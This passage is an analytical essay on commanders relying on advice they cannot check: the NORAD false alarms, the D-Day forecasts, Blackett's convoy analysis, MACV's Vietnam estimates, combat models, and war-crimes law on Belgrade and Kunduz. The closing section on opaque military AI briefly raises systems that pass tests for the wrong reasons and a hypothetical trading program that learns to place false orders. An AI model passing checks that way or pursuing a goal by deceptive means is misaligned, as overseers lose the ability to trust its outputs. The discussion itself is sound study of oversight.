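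A test scenario somehow reached NORAD's live display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at both of the other command posts had noticed anomalies in less than a minute. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars that should have been tracking the missiles detected nothing. A conference of senior officers declared the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

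They could do this because some sensors sent them data without going through NORAD. Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites and the main submarine-missile radar sent their data straight to all four major command posts. They also explain that satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine while radars detected the missile itself, so one natural disturbance was unlikely to fool both. The warning system's designers had deliberately chosen two different physical effects, whereas Newport's depth control and recorder had failed because both measured pressure.

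The officers also had plenty of practice: in 1979 they held 78 conferences, more than one a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. They knew that a warning could be false, whereas the Army had not taught its Patriot crews to expect false warnings. But this familiarity had a drawback. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of a "complacency" about such alerts, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

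Brown's account is probably the most favourable one. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that NORAD had already launched ten fighters and that the President's airborne command post had taken off without him. It also quotes a later memoir by Robert Gates, which says Carter's national security adviser was a minute away from waking the President when he learned that other systems had detected nothing. Another National Security Archive publication reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, and Brown was writing to reassure. But the accounts agree that the sensors had detected no missiles, which was the decisive evidence.

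The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that luck also contributed to the outcome, because officers might have reacted more strongly during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. His worry is reasonable. Four months later, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). If the test scenario had appeared that day, the sensors would have shown real launches too.

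Officers rejected the output within minutes, but nobody established exactly how the scenario got onto the live screens. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers, however, wrote that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Without knowing the cause, the Air Force moved all software testing to a separate $16 million site to reduce the chance of a repeat.

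A different fault still occurred in June 1980, when a bad chip began randomly inserting 2s into messages that should have reported zero missiles. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages, so when Strategic Air Command telephoned, they replied that they had no sign of an attack. This time the false data also looked wrong, since the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. But the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, and the crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later. The instructions were then changed to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sending anyone to the aircraft.

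## How have commanders used staff estimates they could not check?

Commanders can rarely check a staff estimate against another source, as they might compare a warning screen with another sensor, because many estimates concern things that have not happened yet or that nobody can count. But they can question the specialist who made the estimate and find out beforehand how often that specialist is right. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, did both before the D-Day landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944.

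### Three weather centres and one forecast

The invasion needed moonlight for the airborne troops and a low tide around dawn, which would expose the obstacles on the beaches. Only a few days, starting on 5 June, had both, and the next suitable tides came two weeks later. The invasion also needed light winds and fairly high cloud. Lawrence Hogben, who forecast for the Admiralty, recalls that the forecasters put the odds at 13 to one against suitable weather on any one of the possible dates.

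Three weather centres advised Eisenhower: the Met Office's at Dunstable, the Admiralty's in London, and the American air force's at Widewing. They studied the same observations but used different methods. At Widewing, Irving Krick searched 40 years of weather charts for a pattern like the current one and predicted that the weather would develop the same way. He claimed this worked up to five days ahead. The Met Office considers the method well suited to continental climates but much harder to apply in Britain.

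C.K.M. Douglas at Dunstable was the most experienced of the D-Day forecasters. According to Ogden (2001), in *Meteorological Services Leading to D-Day*, Douglas believed that nobody had a scientific basis for predicting the weather more than 48 hours ahead, except in a few very static situations. His colleague Sverre Petterssen used upper-air measurements to predict how storms would move.

The centres argued by scrambled telephone in conferences chaired by James Stagg, who then took a single forecast to Eisenhower. Stagg was not a trained forecaster and had no charts of his own. The head of the Met Office had chosen him for his character and tact, because he would have to reconcile the experts and then stand up to the generals' questions. Eisenhower therefore relied on an adviser who himself relied on experts he could not fully check.

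### The Monday rehearsals

In the spring of 1944 Eisenhower told his staff that the invasion would depend heavily on the forecast and that he wanted to hear "what our weather experts can do". According to Pfeffer, a writer on military history, he tested them by having Stagg forecast the weather each Monday for the rest of the week and report the following Monday how the forecast had turned out. Thursday counted as a mock D-Day. Gose's *D-Day* (2013) adds that Eisenhower went through the steps of deciding whether to invade on that day, and that the team later worked out how his decision would have gone.

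This was a good test because Stagg had to commit to a forecast before anyone knew what the weather would be. It also gave Eisenhower practice in making decisions based on forecasts.

The five-day forecasts did badly. Stagg had an assistant check them, and the check showed that repeating the second day's forecast for the third, fourth and fifth days would have done at least as well. The two-day forecasts were much better, and Hogben counts 18 in May that were substantially correct. Eisenhower had learned roughly how far ahead he could trust the forecasters, which is more useful than a general impression that they were good.

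However, the weather in May was mostly fine, and it is fairly easy to predict more fine weather during a fine spell. Stagg's own checks suggested that forecasts were useful for two or three days in very stable weather but only about one day in complicated weather. The weather became complicated at the beginning of June, so part of the record Eisenhower had seen came from conditions that no longer held.

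### The meetings of 3 to 5 June

The forecasters at Widewing expected high pressure to keep the Channel calm on 5 June, the planned date. Dunstable expected storms, and by 3 June the Admiralty agreed. Colonel Donald Yates, Stagg's deputy and the officer in charge of Widewing, persuaded his forecasters to yield.

That evening Stagg forecast complete cloud cover, at times only 500 feet up, and winds of up to 30 miles per hour with stronger gusts, according to the National WWII Museum's *Pressure, The D-Day Weather Forecast Story*. Eisenhower provisionally postponed the invasion and confirmed the decision before dawn. *The D-Day landing of June 1944* (Welker, Bieli and colleagues, 2014) notes that the Channel was still fairly calm, so he could not have reached that decision from the weather he could see.

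People far below Eisenhower did some of the checking. Early on 3 June, Maureen Flavin, a 21-year-old post office worker at Blacksod on Ireland's west coast, reported a sharp fall in air pressure. The Met Office asked her to confirm the reading later that morning. Eisenhower did not need to know about Flavin as long as his staff queried surprising readings before using them.

On the evening of 4 June Stagg forecast a break in the weather for the morning of the 6th. Widewing and the Admiralty favoured going, and Dunstable agreed after some hesitation. Eisenhower asked how many hours of good weather he could count on and when the bad weather would return, according to a participant's account in The Saturday Evening Post (2010). Stagg answered that the morning would be fair and good weather might last through the afternoon. Air Chief Marshal Tedder, Eisenhower's deputy, asked how much confidence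 the forecast deserved.

These questions were easier to answer honestly than Pound's demand that Denning assure him about *Tirpitz*. When Eisenhower pressed for a longer outlook at one meeting, Stagg refused, saying, "I would be guessing, not behaving as your meteorological advisor." A refusal like this helps a layman by showing where the adviser thinks his knowledge ends.

Eisenhower could also compare the forecast with his planners' written limits, which Gose gives as onshore winds of no more than 12 miles per hour and a cloud base above 3,000 feet. Stagg forecast winds of 8 to 18 miles per hour on the French coast and cloud at 2,500 to 3,000 feet. Yates recalled telling the commanders that about half the bombers would see their targets, about half the paratroopers would land on theirs, and the sea would be over the limit. Eisenhower asked Admiral Ramsay, the naval commander, whether that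 would bother him, and Ramsay said he would get the men ashore.

Eisenhower had to trust the forecast of how the storms would move, but he and his commanders could judge how the predicted weather would affect ships and aircraft. They could also judge the drawbacks of waiting, which meant holding thousands of troops for two weeks and risking the secrecy of the invasion.

Eisenhower also had to trust Stagg to represent the forecasters fairly. Pfeffer says that Stagg and Yates did not raise the centres' differences with Eisenhower in the first days of June, and Krick later wrote that the general had probably never known how bitter the argument was. Knowing about it would have helped him judge the forecast, because one that three centres reach separately deserves more confidence than one that two centres have talked the third into accepting. Stagg had a reasonable case for presenting a single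 forecast, since a general who heard three might pick the one he wanted, but he could still have mentioned that a centre had disagreed.

### How much was luck?

The storm arrived on 5 June, and landings that day would probably have been a disaster, though Krick still maintained in 1984 that they could have succeeded. Krick, Stagg and Petterssen gave such conflicting accounts that Fleming (2004), in *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day*, treats little as certain beyond the postponement, the marginal weather on 6 June and the German forecasters' belief that no invasion was possible.

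The forecast for the 6th was partly wrong. All three centres expected a depression near Shetland to weaken and move north-east. It weakened but moved south-east into the North Sea, which kept the winds on the beaches stronger than they had hoped. The depression also delayed the next storm, which helped the Allies. Persson's *Right for the Wrong Reason?* questions the popular belief that the Allies foresaw a crucial break in the weather. According to the American Meteorological Society's summary of his findings, the expected ridge of fair weather never formed, and winds of about 13 to 24 miles per hour still made the sea very choppy.

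Eleven days later the same centres unanimously forecast calm weather for 19 June, the next possible date. A gale then destroyed one of the two artificial harbours off Normandy. The centres' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because they all used the same observations. Comparing forecasts made with different methods could expose a mistake in one centre's reasoning, but not a storm that was missing from all their data.

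Hogben thinks that arguing by telephone saved the invasion. The forecasters at Widewing alone would have chosen 5 June, and those at Dunstable alone might have refused the 6th and then accepted the 19th. This is plausible, though Hogben was one of the six forecasters. Yates said he would never make a forecast that way again and would have put the best people in one room.

The two-day limit found in Eisenhower's trials seems to have been about right. For ECMWF's *D-Day Analyses* (2014), European forecasters ran a modern weather model on observations from 1944. The model's forecast from 60 hours ahead supported postponing the 5 June landing, but its forecast from 84 hours ahead did not, even though both used some observations made after their nominal starting times.

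Eisenhower could work within that limit because his forces had prepared for it. *D Minus Months* describes the preparations that let the Allies keep the decision open until the last possible hour. On 2 June, for instance, Eisenhower sent the bombardment ships towards France knowing that he could recall them. Such preparations reduced how far ahead he had to trust a forecast he could not make himself.

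### Blackett's convoys

Even a long explanation of the upper air would probably not have helped Eisenhower much. Other specialist advice rests on reasons a commander can follow in minutes once someone has found them, as did some of the advice from operational research, the scientific study of military operations, during the war against the U-boats.

The physicist Patrick Blackett, who became the Admiralty's chief adviser on operational research in December 1941, concluded that large convoys were safer than small ones, contrary to what the Admiralty had long believed. According to a book review by the Naval Submarine League, he found the pattern in statistics on convoys of different sizes, and tested his conclusion by asking himself how he would send his own children across the Atlantic. Another analyst worked out only later why large convoys were safer.

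Merchant ships fill the area of a convoy, while escorts guard its edge. Suppose the convoy is a circle of radius R, with σ merchant ships per square mile and one escort every d miles around the edge. Then:

- Merchant ships: N = σπR²
- Escorts: E = 2πR ÷ d

The Strategist's *Graph of the week* explains that doubling a convoy's radius gives four times as many merchant ships but needs only twice as many escorts. The number of escorts needed therefore grows with the square root of the number of merchant ships. If 40 ships need six escorts, 80 ships need 6 × √2, or about 8.5, while two separate convoys of 40 would need 12. Merging the two convoys and keeping all 12 escorts would make the screen about 40 percent denser than either convoy had alone.

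An admiral with no mathematics beyond school geometry could follow this and raise sensible objections, such as that a U-boat might find a large convoy more easily. According to an estimate in an American naval report reproduced by ibiblio, the area covered by a 50-ship convoy raises the rate of visual sightings by about 50 percent. That is a small increase compared with having 50 ships sail alone, each of which a U-boat might find.

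The records showed that in all but the smallest convoys, each attacking U-boat sank about one ship, whether the convoy had 20 ships or 50. The admiral might also have worried that a U-boat would sink more ships once it got inside a larger convoy, but this finding suggested that doubling a convoy from 40 ships to 80 would roughly halve the share lost to each attacking U-boat.

Knowing the reasons for advice also helps a commander see when it might fail. Bombers can fly over a ring of escorts, so the ring's geometry is little help in judging protection from air attack. Statistics from U-boat attacks alone would not have made this clear.

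Good reasons do not always persuade people, though. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes how Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in peacetime, analysed the defence of convoys mathematically during the First World War. The Admiralty printed his analysis early in 1918 but took no notice of it, and it apparently lay in the vaults until after the Second World War.

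### Completed staff work

The memorandum *Completed Staff Work*, which circulated widely in the U.S. Army from the Second World War onward, instructed staff officers to spare their chief most of this reasoning. It said an officer should study a problem, consult other staff officers and settle on a single proposed action that the chief need only approve or disapprove. The officer should not ask the chief about details, however perplexing, or trouble him with long explanations. The result should usually be one document, ready to sign, with no comment attached.

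The reason is that the chief has less time than the staff. Officers who cannot pass a half-finished problem upward have to think it through, which frees the chief for matters that only he can settle. The memorandum also gives officers the test of whether they would sign the paper themselves and stake their professional reputation on it, which puts pressure on the people who know the subject best.

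The obvious objection is that the chief merely approves what his staff has decided. A chief who receives one proposal sees none of the discarded alternatives and may not know enough to ask about them. The memorandum assumes that a chief will usually recognise the right answer when he sees it. That may be true of a new leave policy, but Eisenhower could not have recognised a correct weather forecast by reading it. Because the staff may not consult the chief along the way, he also cannot redirect the work, and he becomes the kind of bystander that Vego complains about.

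A chief who approves 19 papers out of 20 may have an excellent staff or may have stopped reading, and no one can tell which from the signatures alone. Approving nearly every paper is safest when the chief has tested the staff by other means and questions some of the papers closely, which becomes harder as the number of finished proposals grows, for instance when AI drafts courses of action.

### Vietnam, 1967: a staff that wanted a low number

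Stagg gained nothing by predicting good weather, and everyone would know within two days whether he was right. In Vietnam, the American military command (MACV) had a stake in its own estimate of enemy numbers, and nobody could count the enemy to check it. General William Westmoreland, the head of MACV, was fighting a war of attrition, hoping to kill enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced. A falling enemy total would show that this was working, and his own intelligence staff calculated the total.

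In 1967 MACV and the CIA had to give the President an agreed estimate of enemy strength. MACV put it at just under 300,000. CIA analysts, notably Sam Adams, had studied captured documents and thought the total was at least 500,000 and perhaps 600,000.

The two sides largely agreed on regular troops. They disagreed most about the self-defence militia, part-time fighters who mostly stayed in their own villages, but also about guerrillas, supply troops and political organisers. In May Westmoreland's intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, drafted a cable reporting higher numbers for the irregular forces and organisers, but Westmoreland did not send it on. McChristian later testified that Westmoreland had feared a political bombshell. Westmoreland maintained that he doubted the militia belonged in the total.

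In August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned Washington by cable that including the militia would bring the enemy total to between 420,000 and 431,000. MACV had been "projecting an image of success", he wrote, and reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". He wanted to leave the militia out. In September George Carver, who led the CIA's side in talks in Saigon, told his director that Westmoreland had apparently given what amounted to an order to keep the total below 300,000.

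Within days Carver accepted a compromise. The estimate that went to the President in November gave the enemy's military strength as 223,000 to 248,000. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organisers separately and gave no current figure for the militia.

MACV had a respectable case for leaving the militia out of its count of enemy forces. Many of the militia were old people, women or teenagers, often without guns, and the evidence for their numbers was poor. Adding them mid-war could make the enemy appear to have grown by more than 100,000 when only the method of counting had changed. The CIA's analysts replied that the militia helped to plant the mines and booby traps that killed and wounded many Americans.

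The count of enemy dead also included militia. Suppose, using invented figures, that the enemy has 250,000 soldiers and guerrillas and 150,000 militia, and that 100,000 die in a year, including 30,000 militia. A staff that counts the dead militia but not the living ones will report that the enemy lost 40 percent of its strength. The true loss is 25 percent of the whole force, or 28 percent of the soldiers and guerrillas. A president who knew nothing about intelligence could have found this problem by asking whether the counts of enemy strength and enemy dead covered the same groups.

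The body count was also unreliable because units exaggerated it to please their superiors, according to Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025). Gallitelli cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success.

In January 1968 the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam. Adams blamed the low estimate for leaving Washington unprepared. But the attacking force is usually put at about 80,000, well below even MACV's total, so the low estimate alone cannot explain the surprise. Whether MACV acted dishonestly remains disputed. A 1982 CBS documentary accused it of a conspiracy, and Westmoreland sued CBS but dropped the case in 1985 before the jury decided.

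Leaving out the militia was defensible as long as MACV disclosed it and left them out of the body count as well. A ceiling on the total was much harder to defend, because the staff then had to make the categories fit a number chosen in advance. The CIA's analysts had provided an independent check and found the problem, but the check failed because their superiors preferred an agreed estimate to an open disagreement.

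### Combat models that few people had tested

Staffs still give commanders mathematical models of combat, although few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated, that is, shown by comparison with real events to be trustworthy for their purpose. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) makes both points, drawing the finding about validation from earlier research.

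Predictions about physical systems are easier to validate than predictions about campaigns, which cannot be repeated. Engineers can fire a missile on a test range many times and compare its path with the prediction.

The equations of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer of the early twentieth century, show why this matters. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones until the smaller side is wiped out. If every soldier picks out a target and shoots at it, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing:

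- dA/dt = −kB
- dB/dt = −kA

Here A and B are the numbers left on each side, and k is how quickly one soldier disables enemies. Dividing one equation by the other shows that A² − B² stays constant. The larger side therefore ends with √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866 soldiers, having lost 134.

If the soldiers instead fire blindly into an area, their hits also depend on how many targets are there, so each side loses soldiers at the rate kAB. A − B then stays constant, and the larger side loses 500 soldiers. With the same forces, changing one assumption about how they shoot nearly quadruples the winner's losses. Real battles involve both kinds of fire, along with surprise, fear and retreat.

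Later modellers tried to include more of this. Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, added factors for leadership, training and morale, but South African mathematicians found discrepancies in one of the formulas and doubted that such theories would work in real battles. A 1988 publication for Congress said that neither Joshua Epstein's model nor any other quantitative method could predict the outcome of a real conflict. But Gallitelli also cites Christopher Lawrence, who used a database of 752 battles to argue that force ratios and casualty estimates are useful. Even so, a pattern found across hundreds of battles can be a poor guide to the next one.

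Before the 1991 Gulf War, the U.S. Third Army forecast that the war would last six months and that as many as 20,000 Americans would be killed or wounded in the first five days of fighting, according to *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert*. In mid-February, about a week before the ground attack, the Army's personnel command was still forecasting 20,000 casualties in five days. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) reports that ground combat lasted four days and four hours, after 38 days of bombing. About 150 Americans died in action in the whole war.

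Such forecasts usually combine calculation with judgement, so this error does not show how wrong any particular model was. Planners also had good reason to guess high, because too many hospital beds are better than too few. But a casualty forecast can also influence whether a government goes to war, and for that decision a large overestimate can mislead as badly as a large underestimate.

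## How has the law judged commanders who relied on wrong information?

When a wrong estimate leads a commander to destroy the wrong building or kill the wrong people, judges or prosecutors may have to decide whether the mistake was a crime. They have generally considered what the commander knew, or should have found out, at the time. On that basis, several commanders who were badly wrong have escaped punishment. These outcomes do not necessarily support the argument from precedent, because a commander can be excused for a mistake without having made a real decision.

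### Rendulic in Finnmark

In the autumn of 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's German army retreated from Finland into Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province. Finland had made peace with the Soviet Union, Soviet troops were attacking, and Germany had recalled Rendulic's four best mountain divisions, which halved his strength. He knew that the Soviets could follow him by land and put troops ashore behind him, but he knew little about their intentions because extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. As a precaution, his troops removed most of the population and destroyed the housing, bridges, roads and ports. The Soviets did not pursue him as far as he had expected.

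After the war an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals. The UN War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints much of the tribunal's 1948 judgment. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might well have been unnecessary, but held that they had to consider the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic. They acquitted him on this charge because he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment". Lawyers call this way of judging commanders the Rendulic rule.

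The rule excuses only some mistakes. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which govern land warfare, banned the destruction of enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently required it. A mistake about necessity could excuse Rendulic only because the ban made an exception for necessity. The same judges refused to accept necessity as an excuse for killing innocent inhabitants, and said that commanders must obey the law even if doing so means losing the war. An honest belief was not quite enough either, since the judges also asked whether the conditions Rendulic saw were sufficient for his conclusion. A sincere but groundless fear would presumably have failed that test.

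Rendulic's case is also not a close match for reliance on opaque advice, because he knew that he lacked information about the enemy. Nobody had given him a confident report that he could not check.

His fellow defendant Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who commanded in south-eastern Europe, did not stop German troops from unlawfully killing thousands of people in reprisals, although his headquarters received many reports of the killings. The judges held that a commander cannot plead ignorance of reports sent to his headquarters, because they are meant to inform him, and that he must demand a fuller report if one is plainly inadequate. These rulings concerned crimes in occupied territory, not mistakes about targets, but they show a limit to the Rendulic rule. The judges would excuse an honest mistake, but not ignorance that a commander could have corrected by reading his reports or asking for more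 information.

### Feasible precautions

The modern rule on checking targets is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also refrain from an attack if they should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate, a rule called proportionality. Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reprints a judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights described these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Protocol. The court noted that many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time.

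Some states added declarations when they joined the treaty. Australia's, in the Dutch government's treaty database, states that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information available to them at the time, whatever its source. Algeria's, in WIPO's *Protocol additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, states that the determining factors in judging any decision are the circumstances, means and information available at the time. Germany also declared that decisions should be judged by how things looked before the attack.

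These declarations protect commanders from being judged in hindsight, but they do not make clear when information counts as "available". An organisation may hold a fact that nobody has passed to the commander, as happened in Belgrade.

The most detailed official discussion of the duty to verify targets is the *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, written by a committee that advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The committee called the duty high but not absolute. It said a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about targets, and must direct the forces to use whatever technical means they have to identify targets. If these precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. The committee also held that the crime of unlawful attack requires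 intention or recklessness, so a commander who failed to verify a target through simple negligence would not be guilty of it.

Voss argues in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that lawyers have paid too little attention to how commanders become certain enough to attack. Voss thinks commanders need to understand the intelligence they receive, and that knowing how military intelligence works can help them protect civilians.

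### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about 15. The Americans had meant to hit a building about 300 metres away, the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies.

Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, explained the mistaken bombing to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. The CIA had proposed the target, a headquarters, and had its correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the air force needed coordinates. None of the three maps that an intelligence officer used showed the headquarters or the embassy at its new site. The officer estimated the headquarters' location with intersection and resection, methods that soldiers learn for fixing positions from known points on the ground,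 and picked out the embassy building by mistake. These methods give only an approximate position and are unsuitable for aiming bombs.

The CIA reviewed the proposal at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The package sent to the military contained no warning that the location was uncertain, so the reviewers there took it as established. They compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that an analyst at the government mapping agency had entered in a database. This process, which Tenet himself called circular, might have caught a typing error, but it could not reveal that the coordinates belonged to the wrong building.

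Another check should have shown whether the bombs would endanger an embassy. The staff searched several databases for sensitive sites near the target, but all of them still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. American diplomats had visited the new building, and a report from 1997 gave its correct address, but nobody had updated the databases. As in the Iraqi case that the Butler Review examined, the people who could have spotted the error never saw the material.

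One officer came close to stopping the attack. He learned of the target by chance and remembered that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to raise the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported him, but he left for training without managing to pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the attack was planned for that night and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The officers there thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency.

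The ICTY committee advised against an investigation. It held that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, decided not to investigate any part of the NATO campaign, according to the ICTY's *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000). The CIA did dismiss one officer and reprimand six managers, and the United States agreed to pay China $28 million and the victims' families $4.5 million.

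It makes sense not to blame the aircrew, who had no practical way to discover the error. The reasoning about senior leaders is weaker. If wrong information from another agency were always an excuse, the duty to set up an effective intelligence system would mean very little. Tenet testified that NATO had struck many hundreds of targets with very few errors, which the committee might have cited to show that the system usually worked. But he also said that the CIA did not normally assemble target packages and that this was the first one it had proposed and put together entirely by itself, so the good record came mostly from a different process.

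The committee also had limited evidence. It relied on public documents, interviewed nobody who had directed the bombing, and received only a general reply from NATO to its specific questions. Its advice not to investigate supports the leaders less strongly than an acquittal at trial would have.

### Kunduz, 2009

On 3 September 2009 insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents got people from nearby villages to help them siphon off the fuel. At 1:49 the next morning two American aircraft bombed the tankers on the orders of the base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein. The dead included two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged 12 and 8.

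Klein had relied on an Afghan informant he never spoke to. An interpreter spoke to the informant, and a captain went back and forth between the interpreter and the command centre with the answers. The informant said repeatedly that only insurgents were at the river. Klein had at least seven calls made to check this.

The calls could show whether the situation had changed, but they were not independent checks. If the informant had a one in ten chance of being wrong about who was there, the chance of error after seven calls would still be close to one in ten, whereas seven equally good informants judging independently would all be wrong only once in ten million times.

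Klein also had video from an aircraft, which matched the informant's description of the scene and showed tankers, vehicles and many people. He could not confirm from the video the most important part of the report, that those people were fighters, because the Taliban dressed like civilians. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused. A low pass would have given the people a chance to leave, though it might not have told him who they were.

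Germany's federal prosecutor dropped the case in April 2010. Klein could be guilty of a war crime under German law only if he had intended excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed his statement that he had expected none. The informant had given reliable information a few days earlier, it was the middle of the night, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away in an area that was an insurgent stronghold. The prosecutor also judged the strike lawful, which ruled out a charge of murder. He found that Klein had had no time for further reconnaissance, and that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate. Klein had also chosen smaller bombs than the pilots recommended. In the prosecutor's view, breaking NATO's stricter rules of engagement would not have made the strike unlawful.

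Other investigators were more critical. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 74 civilian dead and said it should have been apparent that many civilians were near the tankers. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians, while the prosecutor thought that about 50 people had been killed or injured. In 2011 a German parliamentary inquiry concluded that Klein had made procedural mistakes, had partly violated the rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike. But it also found that he had acted to the best of his knowledge and that his decision was comprehensible.

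Hanan then took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, complaining only about the investigation. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate and had done so effectively. It criticised Klein's involvement in early inquiries on the ground, but found that this had not undermined the result, because recordings of the radio traffic and the aircraft's thermal images supported his account. The human rights group ECCHR expressed disappointment with the outcome in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), and *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021), published on Verfassungsblog, found it unconvincing. The court did not rule on whether Klein was right to order the strike, because it had not been asked to.

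### Being excused and having decided

Klein clearly made the decision to bomb. He could have refused, he knew people would die, and he had reason to believe the informant. The prosecutor excused him, but not because someone or something else had made the decision.

The leaders who approved the Belgrade target arguably have a stronger excuse, since the error arose in another agency, but they made less of a decision about the building that the bombs hit. They had decided to attack a procurement headquarters, and their only grounds for thinking that the coordinates belonged to it were a target package that contained no caveats. In List's case, the judges treated the failure to stop the killings as his own and found no excuse for it. Whether a commander made a decision is therefore a separate question from whether the commander deserves punishment.

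The cases support the argument from precedent less than they might seem to, because a commander needs an excuse only when something has gone wrong. Nobody blames a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabeled the bottle, but nobody concludes that nurses needn't know what they are giving. After Belgrade, Tenet still wanted reviewers to have an explanation. He said that target proposals in cities should state how confident the analysts are about the location and how they determined it.

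Neither the prosecutor nor the ICTY committee required commanders to understand how every piece of information came about. But Klein was excused partly because he knew who the informant was, how the informant had performed before and how the report compared with the video. In Belgrade, somebody could have explained how the target was located, and a targeting specialist who heard that the method was "intersection and resection" would probably have objected at once. Since the information in both cases could have been explained, neither case shows how a court would treat advice that nobody could explain.

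### What lawyers say about unexplained AI

Traditionally, states do not acquire weapons that break the law, so commanders can assume that the ones they receive are lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, suggests that commanders may likewise rely on AI that supports human decisions, even if nobody can explain how it works, as long as they stay within the limits the state has set for its use.

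Approval of a system gives commanders less protection than it may appear to, because it concerns whether they may use the system, not whether a particular output is true. A soldier can assume that an army rifle is lawful but still has to choose a lawful target. Similarly, a commander who receives a proposed target from an approved system would still have to do everything feasible to verify it.

Boothby is less sure that testing can replace an explanation. A system might pass its tests by reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning might later produce a disastrous error. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to demand more of it where mistakes would do more harm. He suggests that a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a trustworthiness of ten out of ten. Testers could hardly certify that level if they can only try a sample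 of situations.

He accepts that people make mistakes too, but argues that investigators can usually find out what a person did wrong and learn from it. The Belgrade case supports his argument, since the CIA traced the error to an unsuitable method and old data. If an AI system that no one could explain had produced the coordinates, investigators might have found the old data but not why the system chose that building.

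Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that opacity makes the law's requirements harder to meet both before and after an attack. They write mainly about weapons, not software that advises commanders. To judge proportionality, a commander has to predict the harm an attack will do, which is difficult without knowing how changes in the surroundings will affect the weapon. They think it would probably be enough for commanders to understand reasonably well how the system responds to different inputs, without having to trace its algorithm in the field, provided developers and reviewers have looked for its weaknesses and told users about them. They cite the Patriot shootdowns as an example of what can happen otherwise.

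Their argument is strongest when conditions are new. An opaque system can still be predictable if people have tested it thoroughly in conditions like those it will face. But enemies try to create conditions that the testers did not foresee, which makes a good test record less useful.

Opaque AI makes it harder to assign blame after an attack. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof that the accused knew the harm would occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who used a system that nobody understood could say that nobody had foreseen what it would do. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity could shield users and designers by keeping them ignorant. They draw a comparison with the case of Michael Coscia, an American trader convicted of using software to place false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for software that would do this.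 If he had only told a program to maximise profit and it had learned by itself to place false orders, proving his intent would have been much harder.

They conclude that no rule expressly bans opaque AI, but that a state could not use fully opaque weapons and still meet all its obligations. Boothby leaves more to the thresholds that states choose. But both rely mainly on the people who test and review a system to judge it before a commander uses it.

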